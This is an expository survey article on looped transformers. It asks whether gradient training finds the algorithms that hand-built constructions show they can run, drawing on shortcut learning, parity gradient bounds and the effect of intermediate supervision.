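# Does gradient training find the algorithms that looped transformers can provably run?

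## Looped transformers and the question of what they learn

A looped transformer is a neural network that runs its input through the same block of layers several times, feeding each output back in as the next input. An ordinary transformer, the architecture behind current language models, runs its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Reusing one block lets a small network carry out a long computation. Many procedures, such as long division and following a chain of links, similarly repeat one step until they finish.

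Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, introduced the design. Transformers of the time failed at tasks as simple as copying strings longer than those in training. Dehghani and colleagues pointed to the fixed stack of distinct layers, which lacks older recurrent networks' inductive bias, or built-in leaning, towards solutions that repeat operations. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, have since trained a looped large language model with 20 billion parameters that applies each layer twice. Looping saves parameters, but N loops multiply the computation needed for training by about N.

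### The looped update

A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, a digit, a symbol) into a vector. Together these vectors form the state, which each layer updates in two stages. The first stage, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of the others and takes a weighted average of their "value" vectors, giving the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the second stage, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately.

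A looped transformer repeats a block of such layers according to the rule

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

Here e is the embedded input, h(t) is the state after t loops, F is the block, and T is the loop count. F uses the same weights at every loop, which is called weight tying. After the last loop, a readout, usually a single linear map, converts h(T) into a score for each possible answer. A block of L layers looped T times has an effective depth of L × T, the number of layer evaluations it performs. In *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026), a four-layer block looped eight times has 3.22 million parameters, while an untied model of the same effective depth, with 32 separate layers, has 25.72 million.

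Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, distinguish models that take in the input representation e only at the first step from those that take it in at every step, by adding it to the state or concatenating the two. Taking it in at every step is called re-injection. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, argued for re-injection, saying that the influence of the starting state fades as the loops go on. Their models without it diverged soon after passing the number of loops used in training. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) gives much the same reason, that the state can drift away from the input over many loops.

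Recent looped language models also put untied layers before the loop (a prelude) and after it (a coda). *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) describes this arrangement as standard. Sesodia and colleagues left out the prelude, coda and re-injection to isolate the loop, but they added a learned vector that marks the current loop's number. Their block can therefore behave somewhat differently on each loop even though its weights stay the same.

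Training starts with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of these changes. A looped model uses the same weights in every loop, so each weight's gradient is the sum of contributions from all the loops, and a change that improves loop 2 also alters loop 7. Often the loss measures only the final answer, which is called final-answer supervision, so it doesn't favour one way of reaching that answer over another.

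### Following arrows around a cycle

A small task makes the possible routes visible. The input lists the arrows of a cycle in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops H. The right output is the node that lies H arrows further on. Take a cycle of eight nodes:

4→7, 0→3, 6→1, 2→5, 3→6, 7→2, 1→4, 5→0. Start at 3, H = 4.

The walk goes 3→6→1→4→7, so the answer is 7. Sesodia and colleagues used cycles of 16 nodes and up to 15 hops. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses a ten-node version written in 35 tokens: an opening marker, three tokens for each arrow and four for the query. Its loss covers only the node the model outputs after the final loop.

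The obvious procedure for a looped model is to take one hop per loop. The state would hold the current node a and the number r of hops left. While r is above zero, each loop replaces (a, r) with (π(a), r − 1), where π(a) is the node that a's arrow points to. Once r reaches zero, the pair stays the same. Attention suits the lookup well because a query that encodes the current node best matches the key for the arrow that starts there, and the value is that arrow's destination. The rule is the same at every loop, as weight tying requires, and it needs at least H loops. This is the intended algorithm, the one a trainer hopes the model will learn.

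A block with several layers has room for more than one lookup, though, and could make two hops per loop.

| | One hop per loop | Two hops per loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | node 3, 4 hops left | node 3, 4 hops left |
| After loop 1 | node 6, 3 left | node 1, 2 left |
| After loop 2 | node 1, 2 left | node 7, 0 left |
| After loop 3 | node 4, 1 left | node 7, 0 left |
| After loop 4 | node 7, 0 left | node 7, 0 left |

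Sesodia and colleagues found that most of the trained models they examined made about one hop per loop when there were enough loops, and several hops in a loop when there were fewer loops than hops.

Other exact methods do not take the walk in order. A model could compute where two hops lead from each node, then combine that map with itself to get four hops, then eight, so that the number of loops grows only with the logarithm of H. It could also go backwards, since on an eight-node cycle six hops forward and two hops back end at the same node. All these methods give the right answer on every cycle, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

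On 16-node cycles, a model that guesses by always outputting the same node is right one time in 16. Regularities in the data can make guessing much more accurate. In the experiments of Sesodia and colleagues, each prompt has five queries with the same H, and the queries sometimes repeat a starting node. A model that copies earlier answers, without computing any hops, therefore scores about 0.36 on the accuracy measure they tracked during training.

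The shuffling matters for the same reason. If the list gave the arrows in cycle order, the answer would always be in the entry H − 1 places below the starting node's arrow, wrapping around to the top if the list runs out. A model could get every training question right by counting down the list, and then fail on a shuffled one. A rule like this, which gives right answers on the training distribution without carrying out the intended steps, is called a shortcut.

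Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the locations and ignored the shapes. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose such a rule, however large it is.

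"Shortcut" has a second meaning in this literature. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use it for an exact computation that needs far fewer layers than the procedure has steps. For example, a single layer can check whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones by adding up all the bits at once and taking the remainder after dividing by two. The repeated combining of maps described above is a shortcut in this sense, but it is also a legitimate algorithm. The two meanings overlap in practice, since the parallel solutions that Liu and colleagues obtained by ordinary training did poorly on sequence lengths absent from the training data.

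Length generalization is the ability to answer correctly on inputs that need more steps than any in training. In the arrow task, this could mean training on at most five hops and testing on seven. A model that has learned the one-hop rule should pass if it runs for enough loops, but there is no reason to expect this of a model that has learned a rule fitted to short walks. However, *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* gives every hop count its own token, and in such a format the model would not have learned what the token for an unseen hop count means. It could then fail on seven hops even if it had learned the one-hop rule perfectly.

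### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose someone reports that looped transformers can follow arrows. The report could mean any of these:

- Some setting of the weights makes the model run the algorithm.
- Training brings the model to a low loss on the task.
- Training brings the model to that particular algorithm.

Researchers usually prove the existence claim by writing down the weights. In the best-known example, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a block of at most 13 layers by hand so that the loop runs programs. They warned that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with how real language models get theirs.

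Even when suitable weights exist, training may not reach a low loss, because gradient descent has to find them from a random start. On the arrow task, success depended heavily on the learning rate. Sesodia and colleagues counted a training run as a success if the model reached 80 percent accuracy on every hop length from 1 to 15. Their four-layer block looped eight times succeeded in all five runs at a learning rate of 0.001, but in only one of five at 0.0001. The untied 32-layer model, despite its larger size, failed in all five runs at 0.001. It succeeded in four of five at 0.0003, so suitable weights existed for it as well.

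A low loss also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the algorithm, even when it has the capacity to. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained ordinary two-layer transformers to decide which nodes of a 20-node random graph are connected. The models got nearly every new random graph entirely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the failure, because Ye and colleagues proved, for a simplified transformer, that two layers are enough to trace connections up to nine links long, the full length of a ten-node chain. Their analysis of the simplified model points to a shortcut that predicts a connection whenever both nodes have many neighbours, which works well on typical random graphs but fails on chains.

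Those models were not looped, and one might hope that weight tying prevents such outcomes. The modern form of that hope comes from Yang and colleagues (2023), who trained a one-layer looped model on linear regression, with the data points supplied in the prompt. It matched a 12-layer transformer while using a twelfth of the parameters. Its answers also stayed stable when it ran for more loops than in training, as expected of an iterative method that converges to a solution. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) credits Yang and colleagues with the conjecture that looped models can learn to express iterative algorithms.

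Even then, Yang and colleagues' evidence was mixed. When they tripled the scale of the inputs, the looped model did worse than the ordinary one, and they concluded that it "fails to identify an actual algorithm that generalizes to any input distribution". The looped model had reached a low loss on its training distribution without learning a general method like least squares, the textbook solution, which works at any scale.

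Gatmiry and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for a simplified looped model of the same regression task. Under stated conditions, training approaches weights that run gradient descent, one step per loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, ran experiments on other tasks to find out which procedure training selects, as distinct from what the architecture can do. They identify the procedure by counting the loops before the answer stops changing. This count grows in proportion to the length of the input for a step-by-step procedure, grows with the logarithm of the length for a parallel method, and stays flat for a shortcut.

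Training can also produce only an approximation of an algorithm. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model with three loops to find connections in graphs made of four-node paths. With six loops, it made no errors on 16-node paths, which were not in its training data. With fewer loops it missed connections, and with more it began to report false ones, because the learned rule has a small bias that grows with each loop.

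## What hand-built constructions assume

Someone who sets the weights of a looped model by hand can add a layer that corrects small errors in the state before the next loop, so that they don't build up. The looped computer of Giannou and colleagues has such a layer. Almost every step in their proof needs something that training may not supply.

### A computer in ten layers

The machine runs programs that use only one kind of instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses, a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to the instruction at c. Otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. Given unlimited memory, such programs can compute anything a computer can.

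The input is a matrix with one column per position. The first columns are scratch space, the next ones hold the memory, and the rest hold the program. A column's position code is its index in binary, with −1 in place of 0. An instruction consists of the position codes of its three addresses. The scratch space holds the program counter, which is the position code of the next instruction to run.

Each loop runs one instruction, in ten layers:

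| Step | Layers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the instruction | 1 | Attention matches the program counter against the position codes and copies that column into the scratch space |
| Read the two numbers | 1 | Two attention heads (lookups that run side by side) do the same for a and b |
| Subtract | 3 | Feed-forward networks flip the bits of the first number, add one, and add the result to the second |
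| Write the result | 1 | Attention copies the result into the column whose code matches b |
| Branch | 3 | Feed-forward networks check the sign, then set the counter to c or raise it by one |
| Clean up | 1 | A feed-forward network rounds every entry to −1, 0 or 1 |

Suppose a holds 3 and b holds 5. After one loop b holds 2, and the counter moves to the next instruction. If the program later returns to the same instruction, b falls to −1 and the counter jumps to c.

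Giannou and colleagues then replaced subtraction with a set of built-in functions, such as matrix multiplication. They proved that T loops of this second machine run T instructions of any program. A longer program needs more loops, but the block keeps the same number of layers.

### What training would have to supply

The read and write steps must copy one column and ignore the others, but softmax gives every column some weight. Giannou and colleagues therefore multiply the match scores by a large factor λ, which they call the temperature, although a temperature usually divides the scores. With 1,024 positions and ten-bit codes, the right column gets about 28 percent of the weight when λ is 1, 98 percent when λ is 3 and 99.95 percent when λ is 5. They proved that the copying error goes to zero as λ grows, and the clean-up layer removes any remaining error below one half.

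Gradient descent pushes only weakly toward attention this sharp, because once the right column has nearly all the weight, a larger λ barely changes the loss and the gradient fades. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) found a related problem on a very easy task, deciding whether a string of bits starts with a 1. Transformers trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings. Chiang and Cholak explain that training sharpens attention only enough for the first bit to outweigh the others at the training length, and the measured attention weights support this. When they multiplied the match scores by the logarithm of the string's length, the models got every long string right. A trainer can sometimes build an idealization into the architecture instead of relying on gradient descent to learn it.

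The construction also supplies exact position codes. A model that instead learns a separate vector for each position has no useful vector for positions absent from its training data. Even the hand-built codes limit input length, since addressing n columns takes about log₂ n bits and the block must be wide enough to hold them. The proof therefore describes a separate block for each maximum length, and no single set of weights handles inputs of every size.

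Most weights in a hand-built construction are exactly zero, which keeps the counter, the memory and the scratch space from interfering with each other. Training starts from random values instead. Chiang and Cholak attributed training's inability to find their exact solution to the first-bit task to this difference, because the solution needs some values to be exactly zero and random embeddings carried from layer to layer make that unlikely. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) discusses a more general, unproven hypothesis that gradient descent may have trouble finding hand-built solutions because they often store each important quantity in a single number, while solutions that spread information over many numbers are far more common.

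Giannou and colleagues' machine takes its program as part of the input, so its weights amount to an interpreter. In the arrow task, the prompt lists the arrows but gives no instructions for following them. Training would have to put the procedure into the weights, as constructions for a single task do, such as the matrix-power construction for graph connectivity. A proof that an interpreter exists gives no reason to expect training to do this.

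Someone also has to choose a loop count at least as large as the number of instructions the program executes. Extra loops do no harm, because every program ends with an instruction that leaves the memory unchanged and jumps back to itself. A trained model has no such stopping point unless training happens to create one. If the loss covers only the answer after T_train loops, it doesn't directly reward keeping the state unchanged in later loops.

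Numerical precision matters less in this machine because it stores integers as separate bits and rounds them at every loop. Other constructions need finer precision as the input grows, and parity is the best-known case.

### Parity: known weights, failed training

Parity is the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) concluded that self-attention cannot in general emulate finite-state automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. Parity needs only two states, but Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer, without looping, that computes it correctly at every length. The results are compatible because the earlier limit applies to the model's confidence, and a model can be right at every length even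 if its confidence shrinks as strings get longer.

Let k be the number of ones and n the number of positions, including a marker at the start of the string. The construction works as follows:

1. The first layer's attention averages over all positions, which gives k/n.
2. Each position i has a code that includes i/n. A feed-forward network compares i/n with k/n and leaves a mark of size 1/n at position k, and zero everywhere else.
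3. The position code also records whether i is odd or even. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the mark sits at an odd position.

The string 10110 has three ones, so the mark lands on position 3. The parity is odd because 3 is odd. The bit at position 3 does not affect the result.

This algorithm is correct but delicate. The code i/n changes with the length of the string. When n is even, the final difference has size 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant that sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With 1,000 positions and c = 1, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5000004. Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales each position's vector to a fixed size, can make the margin arbitrarily large, but only if the small constant that implementations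 add to avoid dividing by zero is set to zero.

Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, and the same position codes, as the construction. The models did not learn parity with these settings or many others. To see why, Chiang and Cholak took their hand-built model and varied only the weight that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. The loss swung up and down so rapidly around that value that gradient descent would have trouble returning to it after even a small nudge.

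Constructions with less artificial assumptions still don't show whether training would find them. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) constructed a four-layer transformer for parity with ordinary softmax attention, no layer normalization and position codes that do not depend on the string's length. They also proved that one layer is never enough. But their position codes include the tenth power of the position, which is 10^30 at position 1,000, and they studied only what weights can express, without training any models.

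### Why solutions to parity are fragile

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that on long inputs, every transformer of a standard kind that computes parity has the same weakness as Chiang and Cholak's, so the swinging loss is not specific to their choice of weights.

Their argument depends on average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, since flipping any bit changes the answer. It is about √n for majority vote and 1 for the first-bit task.

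Attention averages over many positions, so a single bit normally has little influence on the output. To make every bit count, the model has to magnify small differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that

C · E[B²] ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n,

where s is the average sensitivity and H the number of heads in a layer. C increases with the size of the weights, B measures how much layer normalization magnifies the state across all the layers, and E is the average over inputs. For parity the right-hand side grows roughly as √(n/log n). As strings get longer, then, either the weights or the magnification must grow. The first-bit and majority tasks put no such demand on the average.

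The second part of the argument is that heavy magnification makes a model sensitive to small changes in its weights. Hahn and Rofin measure the average squared change in the output when the weights shift a distance ρ in a random direction, first letting the strings become arbitrarily long and then letting ρ shrink to zero. If the model computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1, the result is at least 1, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the model gets wider. For comparison, a model that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1. So even a tiny shift ruins the model's accuracy once the strings are long enough, and the solution sits at a sharp, isolated point of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights.

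Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on one string length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each length. The sharpness of the solutions rose with length for parity, and was orders of magnitude lower for majority and for the first bit. At 25 bits, sharpness shot up just as the loss dropped. These runs also show that gradient descent can learn parity on short strings of a fixed length, though it is harder to find a solution that still works on longer ones.

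Hahn and Rofin list four gaps in their theorems. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow very long and give no tight figures for ordinary lengths. They cover only functions with a single output, and only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. They also describe the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. The theorems prove that sharp minima exist, but the claim that sharpness is what stops training is an inference, and lower bounds on the gradient for parity point to a separate obstacle.

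The main theorem also does not cover a looped model whose loop count grows with the input, because it fixes the number of layers and requires a width more than 12 times that number. There is good reason to expect such a model to be easier to train. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out the running parity after each bit. Each new value depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so sensitivity stays low at every step, and the solutions stayed flat at lengths of around 300. A loop could update a running parity in the same way, but with final-answer supervision the labels do not include the running values.

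### Compiling the program and training against it

When a model fails to learn a procedure, the cause may be the architecture, the data or the optimization. One way to separate these causes is to set the weights so that the model carries out the procedure, check that it runs, and then train a model of the same kind from scratch. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler for this purpose. The programmer specifies the variables stored at each position, the attention lookups and a set of update rules, and the compiler produces the weights of a looped transformer whose block is a single layer.

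Three hand-built programs compute parity. In two of them, each position combines its own bit with its left neighbour's parity once that parity has been computed. The string 101 becomes 111 after the first loop and 110 after the second, and the final 0 means that the number of ones is even. One of these two programs finds the neighbour by relative position ("one to the left") and the other by absolute position number. The third program counts all the ones in a single step and looks up whether the count is odd.

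All three compiled programs were right on every test string. Shaw and colleagues next ran each program on strings of up to 20 bits and recorded what went into and came out of the feed-forward network at every layer. They trained only that network, on those records, and compiled everything else. This is a generous form of intermediate supervision, and the trained versions all reached 100 percent on strings of up to 20 bits. On longer ones, up to 40 bits, they came apart:

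| Program | Layers for N bits | Accuracy above 20 bits | Accuracy above 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, relative positions | N − 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Sequential, absolute positions | N − 1 | 52% | 51% |
| Count, then look up | 1 | 78% | 50% |

The training data explain the difference. Short strings exercise all seven rules of the relative program, but they contain no position numbers or counts above 20. Shaw and colleagues turned this into a theorem, in which a set of rules is minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change a result on that set. The compiled feed-forward weights are a strict local optimum with respect to changes in a single weight if and only if the rules are minimal. The theorem assumes labels for the intermediate states and a small penalty on large weights, and it does not guarantee that training reaches that optimum.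 But a trainer can use it to check, before training, whether the data exercise the whole procedure. Any part the data never exercise is left undetermined, even with full intermediate labels.

Ordinary training on inputs and outputs did not produce the relative program. Shaw and colleagues tried 8 and 40 layers, tied and untied weights, and relative and absolute positions. All eight combinations scored 100 percent on strings of up to 20 bits, but none exceeded 65 percent on longer strings, and all were near 50 percent on strings with more than 20 ones. The tied 40-layer model with relative positions had enough loops to run the sequential program on every test string, yet it scored 54 percent on the longer ones. The models with relative positions behaved as if they had learned to count and look up, even though the count-and-look-up program needs 31 rules on this training set and the sequential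 program needs only seven. Shaw and colleagues suspect a bias towards algorithms that need few layers, but their experiments don't establish it. They also used one learning rate and 50,000 steps throughout, which is a limitation because the learning rate strongly affected Sesodia and colleagues' results on the arrow task.

The same gap appeared on SCAN, a benchmark in which models turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. A compiled program solved every example, using up to 512 layers. Trained models fitted the training set with as few as two layers but never exceeded 13 percent on the hard test sets, and extra layers did not help.

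Saldyt and Kambhampati later made a similar comparison with graph attention networks, which also repeat one update but pass information only between connected nodes. They compiled breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, and Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths. On graphs larger than those in training, trained networks averaged 95 percent on breadth-first search and 87 percent on Bellman–Ford, but only 12 percent on depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before turning back. Longer training traces for breadth-first search and simpler ones for depth-first search hardly changed the gap, which fits their hypothesis that gradient descent favours procedures that can run in parallel.

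High accuracy did not mean that the networks had learned the compiled procedure. Even for breadth-first search, the learned attention patterns only slightly resembled the compiled ones in the early steps and then diverged from them. Saldyt and Kambhampati also continued training from the compiled weights, and the network could drift away from that correct solution, depending on the order of the training data.

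## Why final answers alone may not teach a multi-step procedure

Shaw and colleagues' check on whether the data cover a whole procedure assumes labels for the intermediate states. A trainer who has only final answers must first determine whether training on them moves the weights towards the procedure at all. On some tasks it barely does, whatever the architecture, and the trainer can often work this out in advance.

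### Parity of a hidden subset

The standard example is a variant of parity. Someone secretly picks k of the n positions in a bit string. The learner gets random strings, each labeled only with the parity of the bits at those positions. If the hidden positions are 2, 3 and 5, the string 011010 has ones at all three, so its label is "odd". To label new strings correctly, the learner in effect has to find the hidden positions.

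A looped model could easily run the procedure by keeping a running parity and updating it with one hidden position per loop. The examples also contain enough information to identify those positions. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, needs only a number of examples proportional to n and about n³ steps.

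Gradient descent can fail to learn a function even when the network can represent it. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n units to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of n input bits. The network was wide enough to represent every possible target, but learning got harder as n grew, and at around 30 bits accuracy stayed at chance.

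### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

Write each bit as +1 (for 0) or −1 (for 1). The parity of a subset S is then the product of its bits,

h_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ, over all i in S,

which is +1 for even and −1 for odd. Now multiply the parities of two different subsets. Every bit that belongs to both appears twice and cancels, which leaves the product of the bits that belong to only one of them. On random strings this is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is zero and the two parities are uncorrelated. Even two subsets that share 14 of their 15 positions give the same label on exactly half of all strings. A model that has found most of the subset therefore gets no credit for it.

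Let p(x) be the output of a model and g(x) the vector of derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. For the squared loss ½(p(x) − h_S(x))², averaged over the whole data distribution, the gradient is

E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h_S(x) g(x)].

The first term is the same for every target. Only the second depends on S, and it measures how strongly each derivative correlates with the right parity. Uncorrelated parities act like perpendicular axes, so no derivative can correlate strongly with many of them at once. Bessel's inequality makes this exact. For the derivative gⱼ with respect to weight j,

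Σ_S (E[h_S(x) gⱼ(x)])² ≤ E[gⱼ(x)²].

Summing over the weights and dividing by the number of possible targets, |H|, gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

Var ≤ G²/|H|.

Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for one target and the mean gradient over all targets, and G² is the expected squared length of g(x).

With 30 bits and a hidden subset of 15, there are 155,117,520 possible targets. The square root of that number is about 12,455, so the gradient for one target typically differs from the mean by at most about 0.00008 G. Estimating the gradient from a batch of B random examples adds sampling noise of roughly G/√B. For 1,000 examples, the noise is about 0.03 G, almost 400 times that difference. Reducing the noise to the size of the difference would take a batch of about 155 million examples.

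The same bound holds for classification losses such as the logistic loss, and the proof requires only a differentiable model and a finite G. A looped transformer is a differentiable function of its tied weights however many loops it runs, so the bound applies to it too. Looping can change G, but this scales both the noise and the limit on the signal.

Kim and Suzuki tested what is in effect a looped model, applying one transformer layer to its own output k − 1 times and training it only on the final answer. The layer's feed-forward function was fixed to multiply two bits, so training only had to find the right positions to attend to. With 64 bits, a hidden subset of k = 32 and 100,000 examples, the model learned nothing. Its loss levelled off almost at once, and its attention weights became nearly uniform. Using several distinct layers instead of one repeated layer did not help.

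### What the bound leaves open

The bound describes the gradient at one fixed setting of the weights, so it does not by itself prove that training fails. To prove that, theorists assume that each gradient has a small error. If the error can mask the part that depends on S, the weights move in the same way for every target and so contain no information about the right one. Kim and Suzuki proved a result of this kind for finite data sets, with k growing in proportion to n. Given exponentially many examples and an exponentially small error, polynomially many gradient steps do essentially no better than always answering 0. With polynomially many examples, the guarantee is much weaker. These theorems also assume worst-case errors, and ordinary rounding may do less harm.

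Older theoretical work on statistical queries reaches the same conclusion. A statistical-query learner chooses functions and receives their averages over the data, each accurate to within a tolerance τ, but has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent with noisy, averaged gradients is a learner of this kind, and no such learner can find hidden parities efficiently.

Averaging matters because the gradients on single examples can still identify the target. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. They also prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on one example at a time can imitate any learner that runs in polynomial time, including Gaussian elimination. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021),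 Abbe, Kamath and colleagues extended this to batches of b examples with gradients rounded to precision ρ. The imitation works if bρ is below 1/8, so a precision of 0.001 allows batches of up to 124. Once b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner.

This is a gap in the impossibility argument, but it offers little practical help because the imitation needs a network designed for the purpose, with carefully chosen starting weights. These results give no reason to think that an ordinary looped transformer with random starting weights would learn Gaussian elimination.

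The bound also depends on the target being hidden. If there is only one possible target, |H| is 1 and the bound says nothing. For this reason, three tasks that all go by the name "parity" need separate treatment:

| Task | What is hidden | Labels | Does the bound limit the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a hidden subset | Which k positions count | One per string | Yes, severely when there are many possible subsets |
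| Parity of all bits | Nothing | One per string | No |
| Prefix parity | Nothing | One per position | No |

Parity of all bits is hard for a different reason, the sharp and fragile solutions that Hahn and Rofin analysed, but gradient descent can learn it on short strings. In prefix parity, as in Hahn and Rofin's easier version of the task, the labels give the running parity after each bit, so they include every step of the computation. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers on prefix parity and on adding one to a binary number, and all of them reached perfect accuracy at the training lengths. These results do not conflict with the failures on hidden subsets.

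The limit on the signal also depends on k, the size of the hidden subset. With 30 bits and k = 2, there are only 435 targets, and the limit rises to about 0.05 G. A trainer can make the same estimate for other tasks by counting the mutually uncorrelated rules that the model would have to distinguish using the final labels.

### Measuring the signal at the start

Few real tasks have a set of alternatives that can be easily counted, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also measured the signal directly, on a task that combines perception with parity. Each input was a set of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. One network scored each image and a second combined the scores.

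When trained on the final label alone, the system learned the task for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely for k = 3 and above, even after 20,000 steps. With an extra loss on each image's slope, it found a good solution within 2,500 steps. Learning the slope of one line is easy, and so is learning the parity of three known bits, so neither part alone explains the failure. For an idealized version of the task, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient across targets shrinks exponentially with k.

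Their measurement compares two quantities at the random starting weights. The signal is the squared length of the average of h(x)g(x), where h(x) is the correct label, and the noise is the variance of h(x)g(x) across examples. The signal-to-noise ratio was extremely small from k = 3 onwards, the same values at which training on final labels failed. A trainer can compute this ratio for a looped model before training it. An estimate from B examples cannot detect a ratio much below 1/B, so an estimate near that level means no signal was detected. The ratio describes only the starting point, and the signal may grow stronger after the model learns something easier.

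### What intermediate labels change

Anyone who knows the hidden subset can easily break its parity into steps. If the hidden positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, the first intermediate label is the parity of bits 2 and 3, the second is the parity of bits 5 and 8, and the final answer combines the two. Each label depends on only two earlier values. There are 435 pairs among 30 bits, so the limit on the signal for a first-level label is about 600 times higher than for the final answer with k = 15.

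Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate labels make parity much easier for a simple recurrent network to learn. They appended these labels to the input and used teacher forcing, which means the model receives the correct earlier labels during training instead of its own predictions. To learn the parity of a subset of n/2 bits with error rate ε, the network needs a number of updates that grows roughly as (n/ε)². Without the intermediate labels, full-batch gradient descent needs exponentially many updates to do noticeably better than chance.

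At test time the model relies on its own earlier predictions. Wies and colleagues showed that its final error rate is then at most the sum of its error rates on the individual steps under teacher forcing. A 100-step procedure with an error rate of 0.01 percent per step therefore fails on at most 1 percent of inputs drawn from the training distribution.

They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. On 32-bit inputs, the model learned easily with intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

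The positive theorem extends to every function computable in polynomial time, provided that the labels include the output of every gate in a circuit for that function. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time without such labels. SGD's ability to imitate other learners doesn't help here, because there is no efficient learner to imitate. But labelling every gate amounts to giving the model the whole procedure. Wies and colleagues left open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels could help in a similar way.

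Kim and Suzuki proved that their one-layer transformer can learn any hidden parity whose size is a power of two in a single large gradient step, given teacher forcing and a number of examples that grows slightly faster than n². At the start, attention is uniform, and each intermediate label correlates with the product of exactly one pair of earlier values. The gradient on the two attention weights for that pair is of order 1/n², and every other gradient is smaller, so one large step raises the correct weights far above the rest.

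They also studied training without teacher forcing, which is closer to how a looped model works because each step builds on the model's own output. The theorem still guarantees success in log₂ k gradient steps, but only with several additions. The loss covers all the intermediate values, a mask makes each level of the tree depend only on lower levels, and a filter sets later outputs to zero until the previous level is informative. The proof also rounds the weights to whole numbers after each update.

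The experiments suggest that some such control is necessary. With 64 bits and k = 32, a model trained with intermediate labels but without teacher forcing or the filter reduced its loss on the intermediate values, but its final answers never got better than chance, and training eventually became unstable. Because of errors at the lower levels, the top level had no useful values to combine. Teacher forcing and the filter each solved the task, and the filter made the model learn one level after another. A looped model with a label at every loop could have the same problem, because each loop starts from the state the previous one produced.

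Language models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words raise a related problem. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a staged training method. At stage j, the model replaces the first j steps of a written solution with vectors, and the loss covers the remaining written steps. Until the final stages, the newest vectors therefore come just before a labelled step, which gives them a strong training signal.

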